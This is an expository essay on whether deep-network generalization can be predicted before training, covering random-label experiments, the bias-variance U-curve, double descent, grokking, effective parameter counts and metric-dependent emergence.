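# Predicting generalization in deep networks: the search for a single theory of whether, when and how sharply it appears

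## What it means for a network to generalize

Generalization is a trained model's ability to perform well on examples that played no part in its training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them so that the function's outputs match known examples. The purpose is usually to get good outputs for new examples. Someone who trains a network to sort photographs, for instance, already has the right answers for the training photographs and wants answers for other ones. Researchers have long asked whether success on training examples carries over to new ones, and the question remains open for deep networks, which stack many layers of parameters.

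### Two runs with the same training accuracy

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network, a small version of Inception, twice. Both times they used the 50,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first run used the true labels. The second used random ones, so a frog might be labeled "truck". They changed nothing else. In both runs, the network's answers eventually matched the given label for 100% of the training photographs. On new photographs, the network trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time. The one trained on random labels was right 9.78% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

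The two runs differed only in their labels, and a person who looked through a few dozen of them would have spotted the difference at once. The network had 1,649,402 parameters in both runs, and the training settings were the same. Training accuracy would not have distinguished the runs even afterwards, although training on the random labels took longer by a small constant factor. A rule that uses only the network and the training procedure gives the same forecast for both runs, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

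When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of its training data, but its error on new photographs rose steadily, up to 90%, as they randomized more labels. A network can therefore score perfectly in training and get almost any result on new data.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

The training set is the collection of examples used to train the network, each consisting of an input x and its correct output y. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples the network gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Training procedures use a loss because it changes smoothly as the parameters change, whereas accuracy changes in jumps.

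The standard definitions are short. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, write the average loss of a network f over a training set S of n examples as

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

This is the empirical risk, or simply the training loss. The population risk is the same average over everything that the source of the data could produce:

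R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the expected value over a freshly drawn example (X, Y). The generalization gap is the difference between them, R(f) − R_S(f). It follows that

R(f) = R_S(f) + generalization gap.

Hardt and Recht call this identity tautological, yet important. If training has already made the first term small, only the gap remains a concern. The identity also holds for error rates in place of losses. In the two Inception runs the training error was zero, so the measured gap equals the error on new photographs, which was 14.25 percentage points for the true labels and 90.22 for the random ones.

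A network can have a small generalization gap and still perform badly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network. On a task with ten equally common classes, it will be wrong about 90% of the time on both training examples and new ones, so its gap is near zero even though it is useless as a classifier. To predict performance, a theory that bounds the gap needs a separate account of the training error.

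Terminology also varies in the literature. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap, while other writers use it for the population risk. The two are equal when a run ends with zero training error, but otherwise confusing them can mislead readers.

Nobody can compute the population risk directly, because that would require every example the source could produce. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to hold back a separate set of examples from the same source, called the test set, and use the network's performance on it as an estimate. CIFAR-10 has a test set of 10,000 photographs, so at an accuracy near 86% the standard error is about a third of a percentage point. Chance in the choice of test photographs therefore cannot explain a difference like the one between 85.75% and 9.78%. The estimate is reliable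 only if the test set plays no part in training. If developers keep adjusting a network until its test score improves, the test examples no longer count as new, so developers usually make such choices using other data, often another held-back portion called the validation set.

### How training works

Nearly all deep networks learn by some form of gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the training loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A step of gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

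new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient.

The learning rate, η, controls the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow when the set is large, so at each step practitioners compute it over a small random portion, called a minibatch. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the usual routine, which is to shuffle the training set, divide it into minibatches of equal size, and use each in turn. One complete pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 photographs and minibatches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and a run of 350 epochs takes about 137,000.

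*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that practitioners seldom have trouble reaching a low training loss with deep networks, even though they train them by gradient descent. Specialists in numerical optimization usually discourage that method, often with good reason according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), since it can be slow, is sensitive to the step size and the starting point, and can get stuck. Fitting the training data is easier than generalizing, and success at it is a poor guide to whether a network will generalize. Hardt and Recht point out that the same optimizer also drives the loss to zero on random labels, so even a proof that training always succeeds might not help explain why a network generalizes.

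The initialization is the set of values that the parameters have before the first training step. Normally a program draws them at random from a narrow range around zero. The choice of initialization can greatly affect test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels from two different starting points. One run began from ordinary random weights. The other began from weights prepared by training the network on copies of the same photographs, with some pixels blanked out and with random labels. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but test accuracy, averaged over five repetitions, was 84.8% from the ordinary start and 56.0% from the prepared one.

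In the experiment with random labels, no function could have done better than chance, because the labels had no connection with the pictures. Here a good solution existed and the same network could represent it, but the same training procedure reached it from only one of the two starting points. Liu and colleagues also found that the weights moved only about a fifth as far from the prepared start as from a random one, relative to their final size. Training from the prepared start had ended at a nearby set of weights that fitted the true labels but kept much of the damage.

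The prepared start is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that separate runs from ordinary random starts tend to generalize about equally well. The exact random draw may therefore matter little in everyday training. The result still complicates a theory of generalization, because the network and the dataset together do not determine the outcome.

Regularization is the general name for measures that steer training towards some solutions and away from others, usually towards simpler ones. One common kind is data augmentation, which alters the training examples as training goes on, for instance by cropping each photograph at random. Another is weight decay. In its basic form it adds a penalty to the training loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength. The slope of that penalty for a weight w is λw, so a step of gradient descent becomes

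new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × (slope of the loss).

Each weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ at every step unless the gradient from the data offsets the shrinkage. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.0005, that fraction is 1 in 20,000.

The effect of a regularizer depends on the rest of the set-up, so a forecast cannot assume a fixed gain from it. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay raised the test accuracy of their Inception network only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and they concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap. Liu and colleagues found much larger effects from the bad start. Weight decay alone raised test accuracy from 56.0% to 83.2%, and augmentation alone raised it to 89.4%. With both, the bad start lowered accuracy by only half a point, from 94.7% to 94.2%. The two results are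 compatible because an ordinary run on these photographs already tends to end at a decent solution, which leaves weight decay little to correct, while a run that begins in a bad region needs something to move it out.

### Interpolation and overparametrization

A network interpolates its training data when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. The simplest interpolator is a filing cabinet, which Isola (2024) uses in *Lecture 6* of an MIT deep learning course as an image of pure memorization. Each training example goes in a drawer and is looked up on request. The cabinet makes no errors on the examples it holds but cannot answer for any others. A network that interpolates can also perform well on new examples, as Inception did when trained on true labels. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) calls interpolation "neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization".

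A network is overparametrized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to interpolate its training data. The number it needs can be low. Zhang and colleagues constructed a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the count of numbers that describe each input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072, and the formula gives about 103,000 parameters for 50,000 photographs. Their Inception network had sixteen times as many. The formula does not apply directly to Inception because its design is different, but its perfect fit to random labels shows that it had more parameters than it needed.

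An overparametrized network can fit its training set in many ways, and the training data alone don't determine which of them will work on new examples. Two phenomena make the question harder because they concern how test error changes as well as its final value. In double descent, as model size or training time increases, test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the network can first fit its training set exactly, and then falls again. In grokking, a network performs well on test data only long after it has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports a small network that learned the half of an arithmetic table it was trained on in under a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to get the other half right.

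### New data from the same source

So far, "new data" has meant test examples drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Generalizing to a different distribution is a separate problem. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained by day in a park and tested at night in a city. The system might have a tiny generalization gap on new daytime scenes in the park and still fail in the city. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) distinguishes the two problems by defining distributional error as the increase in error when training and test data no longer come from the same distribution. Even a difference in class frequencies is enough, as when some classes are rare in the training set and common in the test set.

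The subject here is the first problem, performance on the same distribution. It is the narrower of the two, and solving it would not tell us how a network performs in the city at night, which depends on how the new conditions differ from the old ones. But it is a natural place to begin. Everything that goes into training is available before it starts, yet in the experiments above, the same network, with the same training accuracy, reached test accuracies anywhere from chance to well over 80%.

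Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress how unusual it is that prediction is so hard when researchers can write down the network, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. They attribute this to the complex ways these parts interact. They are optimistic that a theory is emerging, but they grant that no unified framework exists yet and that training methods come largely from trial and error. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says more broadly that how and why general-purpose systems acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

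The question is whether anyone can predict before training, given a network, a dataset and a training budget (the number of steps and the optimizer settings), whether the network will do well on new data, when it will start to, and how sharply its performance will improve. Without such predictions, developers find out what a training run yields mainly by paying to run it.

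## The U-shaped curve and where it fails

Long before deep learning, statisticians had a simple way to forecast generalization using only the size, or flexibility, of the model. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, because the model becomes able to represent the real pattern, and then rises, because it begins to fit accidents of the training sample. A plot of test error against model size is therefore U-shaped. The curve rests on a theorem and an added assumption, and the assumption often fails for deep networks.

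### The theorem and the assumption

The theorem concerns squared error. Suppose that each output is y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is the true pattern and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². Training on a set S produces a model f_S. Another draw of S would have produced another model, so let f̄(x) stand for the prediction at x averaged over all the training sets that the source could supply. The error on a new example is then

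y − f_S(x) = [f*(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f_S(x)] + ε.

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because f̄(x) − f_S(x) has mean zero over training sets, and the noise in a new example has mean zero and does not depend on S. This leaves

expected squared error at x = [f*(x) − f̄(x)]² + E[(f_S(x) − f̄(x))²] + s².

The squared bias, [f*(x) − f̄(x)]², is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from infinitely many training sets. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has a large bias. The variance, E[(f_S(x) − f̄(x))²], measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The noise, s², is the lowest expected error any model can achieve.

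This identity holds for models of every size. To get a U-shaped curve from it, we must also assume that squared bias falls and variance rises as the model grows, with bias falling faster than variance rises at first and more slowly later. The assumption about bias is plausible, since a larger model can usually represent whatever a smaller one could. The assumption about variance is an empirical claim about particular methods. It holds for many of the small models that statisticians traditionally used, but the identity also allows variance to fall again at larger sizes.

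Under this assumption, the curve has one minimum, so an analyst can enlarge the model until the error on held-out data starts to rise, and then stop. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes this search for a "sweet spot" between underfitting and overfitting as the standard guide to choosing a model. Several classical selection criteria avoid the need for held-out data by adding a penalty for the number of parameters to the training error. The paper also quotes a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", but the Inception network trained on true labels is one of many exceptions.

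### A second descent past the interpolation threshold

Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Their clearest example is a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the second layer, while the first keeps its random starting weights. They trained networks of this kind, with different numbers of first-layer units, on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With few units, test error followed the U. At 10,000 units, one for each training image, training error reached zero and the network could no longer classify new digits. With still more units, test error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent.

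*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) traces the pattern, which predates its name, to a 1989 study of linear regression.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the size of the second-layer weights. At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits the data, and its values may have to be huge to make poorly suited units fit every training point. Beyond the threshold, many settings fit, and their procedure chose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to give a smoother function. In a demonstration with ten data points, the scaled norm (overall length) of the weights was about 695 with 40 random units and 159 with 4,000.

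Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in networks that trained both layers. With 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units in this design), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same rule of thumb, the peak for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would come near a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, and they thought the classical U was the better guide for those networks. Even a very large network can lie to the left of the peak if its dataset is large enough.

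### Size, training time and the amount of data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in deeper networks. They varied the width of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a five-layer convolutional network, and of transformers trained to translate between languages. They used no weight decay except when studying regularization itself. In many experiments they also added label noise by replacing a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong ones.

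When ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error levelled off near the interpolation threshold as width increased. Adding label noise turned this plateau into a peak. A peak also appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise is only a convenient way to make the data harder for the network to represent, and that any such mismatch between network and data would produce a peak. Wrong labels take a larger network to fit, so adding them moves the threshold, and the peak with it, towards larger sizes, as does data augmentation.

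Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, an effect that "Deep Double Descent" calls epoch-wise double descent. The paper reports it in wide ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, where test error rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. In networks of intermediate width, which could barely fit the training set, test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. In narrow networks, it only fell. The paper found no epoch-wise double descent in any setting without added label noise, even where test error clearly peaked as model size increased.

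More training data can also make a network perform worse. Some transformers of intermediate size translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000, and OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, notes that these runs had no added label noise. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger network, so a network well past the peak in test error with 4,000 pairs can be at the peak with 18,000.

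To bring the three cases together, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced model size with a quantity they call effective model complexity. For a training procedure T and a small tolerance e, it is

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most e.

The training procedure includes the network, the optimizer and the number of steps, so longer training raises the EMC. The researchers hypothesize that any change that raises the EMC will lower test error when the EMC is sufficiently below or above the actual number of examples, and may raise it when the two are close. This hypothesis covers all three experiments, but they acknowledge that it has gaps as a forecast. They set e to 0.1 by rule of thumb, have no formal definition of "sufficiently", and do not know what determines the width of the range where test error may rise. Measuring the EMC also requires training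 the network on sets of several sizes.

Later work has concentrated on the epoch-wise form. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports the same dependence on size in convolutional networks trained with 20% noisy labels, where only those wide enough to interpolate showed a second descent within 4,000 epochs. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) attributes the effect to noise in the data combined with features that the network learns at different speeds. It reports that deleting the slow features from the inputs removes the peak but makes the network generalize worse, while changing the training dynamics removes it without hurting test performance.

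The January 2026 study by Kubo and colleagues shows more clearly how hard it is to forecast a second descent. They trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The layer sizes imply about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million parameters, all far above the threshold of 500,000 given by the rule of examples times classes. All three networks ended up fitting the clean and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the seven-layer network showed a second descent. It learned the clean examples in the first 100 epochs, then learned the wrong labels while its test loss rose, and began to improve again around epoch 7,000. The other two trained for a million epochs, ten times as long, but the five-layer network's test loss stagnated and the three-layer network's rose.

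Kubo and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. In the seven-layer network, the average internal signals for correctly and wrongly labeled pictures of the same class became more distinct during training. They suggest that part of the network learned the real pattern while the rest fit the wrong labels. But the five-layer network separated the two kinds of picture about as much, so separation alone cannot be sufficient. They also saw a single unit in an early layer become far more active than its neighbours at about the time the second descent began. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks, but only near the end of their million epochs. The study cannot isolate a cause because it compares only three networks, which differ in both depth and size. It does show that a parameter count well past the threshold and a near-perfect fit to the training data are not enough to predict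 whether a second descent will occur.

### An example with exact formulas

Linear regression reproduces the peak in a form simple enough to calculate by hand. Let a model have p input features, independent of each other and each with variance 1, and let the output be a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance s². Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal. With n training examples, the ratio that matters is g = p/n. Below g = 1, least squares has a unique solution. Above it, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and minimum-norm least squares selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse this set-up when n and p are both large. The test error above the noise floor is

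s²g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

Below the threshold, the solution is unbiased and all of the error is variance. This variance grows without limit as g approaches 1, because fewer spare examples remain to average out the noise. Above the threshold, n examples can determine only n of the p directions in which the weights might point, so the model misses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the signal. The variance due to noise, s²/(g − 1), now falls as p grows, because the solution spreads the noise over more weights. This contradicts the assumption behind the U-shaped curve that variance cannot fall as model size increases.

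The middle column of the table gives the results for r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, and the right-hand column gives those for a variation described below.

| g (parameters per example) | Error above noise, all features visible | Error above noise, some features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 5.02 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
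| 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With all features visible, the error peaks, but overparametrized models never beat the best underparametrized ones. Their lowest error is 0.75, at g = 2, and any model with g below 0.75 has a lower error. As g grows past 2, the error climbs towards 1, the error from always predicting zero. The same column shows how more data can hurt, the effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With p fixed at 1,000, going from 500 examples to 909 lowers g from 2 to 1.1 and raises the error from 0.75 to 2.59.

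Large networks do often beat small ones, so the example is incomplete. Its basic form gives the model every relevant feature at every size. Hastie and colleagues also treat a misspecified case, in which the output depends partly on features that the model does not receive. If the features it does receive carry a fraction κ of the signal, the rest of the signal acts as additional noise. The formulas then take κr² in place of r² and s² + (1 − κ)r² in place of s², and (1 − κ)r² is added to the result for the missing signal. A larger model normally receives more features, so κ should increase with g.

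The right-hand column assumes, for illustration, that the hidden share 1 − κ shrinks as 1/(1 + g)². The error now follows a shallow U on the left, with a minimum of 0.93, and a second descent that reaches 0.84 at g = 3, so the larger model does better. If the hidden share instead shrinks as 1/(1 + g)⁵, a small model already captures most of the signal and the result reverses, with a best error of about 0.48 on the left and 0.76 on the right. Whether the second descent reaches a lower error than the first therefore depends on how the data's signal is spread over the features, and can't be determined from model size alone.

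### Defending the U with a different measure of size

Some statisticians reply that the U-shaped curve is sound and that the experiments put the wrong quantity on the horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks. One used decision trees, which sort examples into groups, called leaves, and predict the average output of each leaf. Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then increased the parameter count by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves, test error either followed a U or fell steadily and levelled off. Adding trees only lowered it. The double descent came from switching from adding leaves to adding trees partway along the axis,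 and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

Regression on random features switches in a similar way, though less visibly. Up to n features, each new feature adds a weight for the data to determine. Past n, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n dimensions, and extra features merely improve the set of directions those dimensions come from.

Curth and colleagues then proposed a measure of size that takes such differences into account. All the methods they studied predict by taking a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights w₁(x), …, w_n(x) that depend on the new input x. The effective number of parameters is

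n × the average over inputs x of [w₁(x)² + … + w_n(x)²].

A method that averages the k nearest of n training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is n/k. Copying the single nearest example uses n effective parameters, and averaging the whole training set uses one. The count also depends on which inputs it is averaged over. Interpolating regression returns each example's label on the training inputs, so the count there stays at n however large the model grows. On new inputs, the count falls once the model grows past the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped for trees, for boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and for random-feature regression.

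The least-squares example folds in the same way. Let v be the effective number on new inputs divided by n. It equals g/(1 − g) below the threshold and 1/(g − 1) above it, so it peaks at g = 1 and then declines. The error of the overparametrized models with all features visible is r²/(1 + v) + s²v, which is a U-shaped function of v with its minimum at v = 1. But v alone does not determine the error, since g = 0.5 and g = 2 both give v = 1 and their errors are 0.25 and 0.75.

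For linear regression, an analyst can compute this number from the inputs alone, before fitting anything. Deep networks are harder because their features change during training, and Curth and colleagues left that case open. A year later, in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) addressed it by approximating the change that each training step makes to the network's outputs as a linear function of the change in its weights. Under squared loss, adding up these changes expresses each prediction in terms of the training labels and the network's initial outputs, and the coefficients on the labels yield an effective number of parameters. In small networks trained to tell cats from dogs, they link double descent to a divergence between the effective numbers on training and test inputs. Computing these numbers requires the gradient of the output for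 every training and test example at every step. This takes more computation than the training itself, and the result is available only after training.

Researchers also disagree on which effective number to use. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains double descent by an effective dimensionality that rises up to the threshold and then falls, in both a linear model and ResNet18. Curth and colleagues object that an earlier measure, based on the curvature of the training loss, does not fall past the threshold in linear regression and so cannot explain the second descent there.

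### Defending the U by tuning the peak away

Regularization can also eliminate the peak. In the least-squares example with all features visible, weight decay of the best strength makes the error rise smoothly with g, from 0.18 at g = 0.5 to 0.35 at 0.9, 0.43 at 1.1, 0.64 at 2 and 0.92 at 10. The best strength is gs²/r² when the penalty is added to the average squared training error. Because an analyst rarely knows the ratio of noise to signal in advance, the strength is normally chosen by fitting the model at several values and comparing the results on held-out data.

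The peak may be uncommon in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of ordinary regularization such as early stopping. Another possible reason, suggested by the ImageNet calculation, is that very large datasets keep many networks below the threshold.

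Regularization at a fixed setting is less dependable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping each run at its best moment usually removed the peak in test error as model size grows, but the peak remained for ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. They also report double descent in a convolutional network trained with weight decay. Test error showed double descent again when they fixed the network and varied the strength of weight decay, so someone who picks a strength without trying several could land on the peak. Early stopping is similarly limited as a way to forecast generalization, because finding the best moment to stop requires watching held-out error during the run.

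Neither defence makes it possible to predict a deep network's generalization from one number known in advance, which was the appeal of the U-shaped curve. The curve gives a clear prediction of whether a network will generalize, but that prediction is often wrong past the threshold. Double descent replaces it with a region where error may rise, and the position of that region depends on the labels, the optimizer and the length of training as well as on size. The epoch-wise experiments show the possible shapes of the curve but provide no formula for when improvement will come, so they could not have predicted epoch 7,000 for one of Kubo and colleagues' networks or the lack of a second descent in the other two. Only the regression formulas predict how sharply error rises and falls. They require the ratio of parameters to examples, the strength of the signal, the noise and the share of the signal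 available to the model, and they apply only to features that stay fixed during training.

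## What a single predictor would take in and give out

The regression formulas already give the test error before anyone fits a model. A single predictor would do the same for deep networks. It would take a network, a dataset and a training budget, return the test error at every step of training, and use less compute than the training run.

### The inputs and the curve

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task (the loss that training lowers) and its learning rule, in which they include the initialization and settings such as the learning rate. With the number of steps, T, added to these, the predictor is a map

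(architecture, data, task, learning rule, T) → test error after steps 1, 2, …, T.

Leaving out an input can ruin the forecast, as the runs with random labels and with the prepared starting weights showed.

Because initial weights are normally random, the predictor would usually receive the distribution they are drawn from. It should then return a distribution of accuracy curves, since an average can mislead. Suppose half the runs jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy at step 10,000 and the other half at step 100,000. The average curve would rise in two stages with a long plateau between them, unlike the curve of any single run.

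### Whether, when and how sharply

The first question is whether the curve reaches a chosen level of test accuracy within the training budget. The answer depends on both the level and the budget. Power and colleagues trained a network that took close to a million steps to learn the second half of its arithmetic table, so the answer for that network is no at 10,000 steps and yes at a million. A finite run can't rule out that a network would generalize with more training.

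The second reading is when the network reaches the level, given as two numbers. One is the step count, which determines how much compute the run takes. The other is the ratio of that count to the number of steps the network needed to reach the same level on its training data. The ratio is not far above 1 in an ordinary run, but it was around 1,000 in the run by Power and colleagues. It makes runs at different speeds comparable, because halving a small learning rate roughly doubles both counts and leaves the ratio about the same. If test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in epoch-wise double descent, the natural convention is to use the last time it crosses the level.

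Sharpness can be measured by dividing the step at which test accuracy has completed 90% of its total rise over the run by the step at which it has completed 10%. A sudden jump gives a ratio near 1. If accuracy instead approaches its final value exponentially, as 1 − e^(−t/τ), the ratio is ln 10 / ln(10/9), or about 22, whatever the time constant τ.

By this measure, if two climbs take the same number of steps, the later one is sharper. A climb from step 900,000 to step 1,000,000 has a ratio of 1.1, while one from step 10,000 to step 110,000 has a ratio of 11. That suits grokking, where the climb is strikingly short compared with the wait before it. Someone budgeting compute for the climb would look at the difference in steps instead.

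### Sharpness depends on the metric

Much of the argument about sudden improvement concerns language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "emergent abilities" as capabilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once model size or computing power passes a threshold. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness may come from the choice of metric. Many tests count an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

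The table applies this to a model whose per-token accuracy follows the smooth exponential curve above.

| Time, in units of τ | Per-token accuracy | Ten-token exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

When the model gets half of its tokens right, its exact-match score is still almost zero. In the same run, the sharpness ratio is 22 for per-token accuracy and 2.9 for exact match, and exact match reaches 50% almost four times as late as per-token accuracy.

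Some jumps in ability still appear when performance is measured with a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using models saved partway through training. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three stayed flat until the training loss on general text fell below a certain threshold, and then improved. This is evidence against the view that metrics create every jump. The paper therefore proposes to define an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Predicting when a jump will happen still requires a forecast of when the loss will reach the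 threshold.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It also notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors had allowed for some real discontinuities. A 2025 review, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concludes that the answer depends on the task and on what counts as mastering it. The same doubt applies to grokking. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, researchers have observed that grokking often looks dramatic because they plot accuracy, and that it looks less remarkable when they plot the loss.

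Averaging can also hide a jump. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a 2026 essay by a researcher in the field, describes the view that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, each occurring when the network abruptly learns one capability. Suppose a network learns 100 capabilities, each in a single step, at times spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000. Each capability has a sharpness ratio of 1, but their average has a ratio of about 250.

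A forecast of sharpness means little unless it specifies the metric and the set of examples. Knowing the average of one metric is also not enough to calculate another. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and token errors are independent. If every answer has a per-token accuracy of 0.9, exact match is 0.35. If half the answers have 1.0 and the other half 0.8, the average is still 0.9 but exact match is 0.55. The most useful predictor would forecast the probability of a correct output for each kind of example, and anyone could then compute whichever score they wanted.

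### Forecasts that do not count

A forecast can be made before training, early in training or after it. Before training, it can use only the inputs listed above, and only this kind of forecast meets the full definition of a single predictor. Early in training, it can also use the losses and weights from the first steps. A forecast at this stage can still save most of the compute. In the run by Power and colleagues, the network had already fitted its training data by step 1,000, with 99.9% of the steps still to come. After training, a rule can use the finished weights to estimate how the network will do on new data. This saves no training compute, but it might explain the result, or replace a test set when labelled examples are scarce.

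One perfectly accurate way to predict generalization is to run the training. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers already have an exact mathematical account of every network, because they can compute each activation, gradient and weight change. This account predicts everything at the level of individual numbers, including grokking and double descent. They call it trivial because it teaches no general principle that would help with another network. *thoughts on learning mechanics* makes a similar point more hopefully, noting that in deep learning, unlike physics, the fundamental laws were known from the start. The difficulty is getting from those laws to a result without computing every step. The predictor defined here can't compute every step, because its definition limits how much computation it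 may use.

A validation set does not forecast generalization, because it measures only the model's performance so far. In a run that will grok, validation accuracy can stay low for hundreds of thousands of steps, and someone who relied on it alone would probably stop training too early.

A third kind of empty answer is a formula fitted to results after they are known. Jeffares and van der Schaar made one up as a warning. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' parameters and counted how many were prime numbers. The count closely tracked test performance in both cases, without using any test labels. Nobody would expect it to work on a new network. A more plausible measure deserves the same suspicion until it has predicted the results of runs that its inventors had not seen.

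### Why the predictor needs a description of the data

The Inception experiment showed that the same network, trained the same way, can generalize with one set of labels and fail to generalize with another. Simon and colleagues cite a more general result from a 1996 paper by Wolpert, the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data.

A predictor that knows nothing about the data can't forecast that a network will do better than guessing. Suppose each input has one of two labels, and three inputs are missing from the training set. There are eight ways to label those three. Whatever the trained network answers, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last. The average is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, however the network learned. So if all labellings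 are equally likely, no learning method does better than guessing on these inputs.

Real data are not like that, and networks succeed because the patterns in real data suit them. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan's review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, one commenter argued that a theory of data is the missing piece, since the ability to generalize must reflect structure that the training data share with the new task. Chan, a researcher who writes about AI safety, replied that the theorem also requires the learner to have suitable preferences, pointing out that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The eight-labelling example supports both of them, because a learner beats 50% only if some labellings are likelier than others and the learner favours those. The predictor therefore needs information about the data and the learner together.

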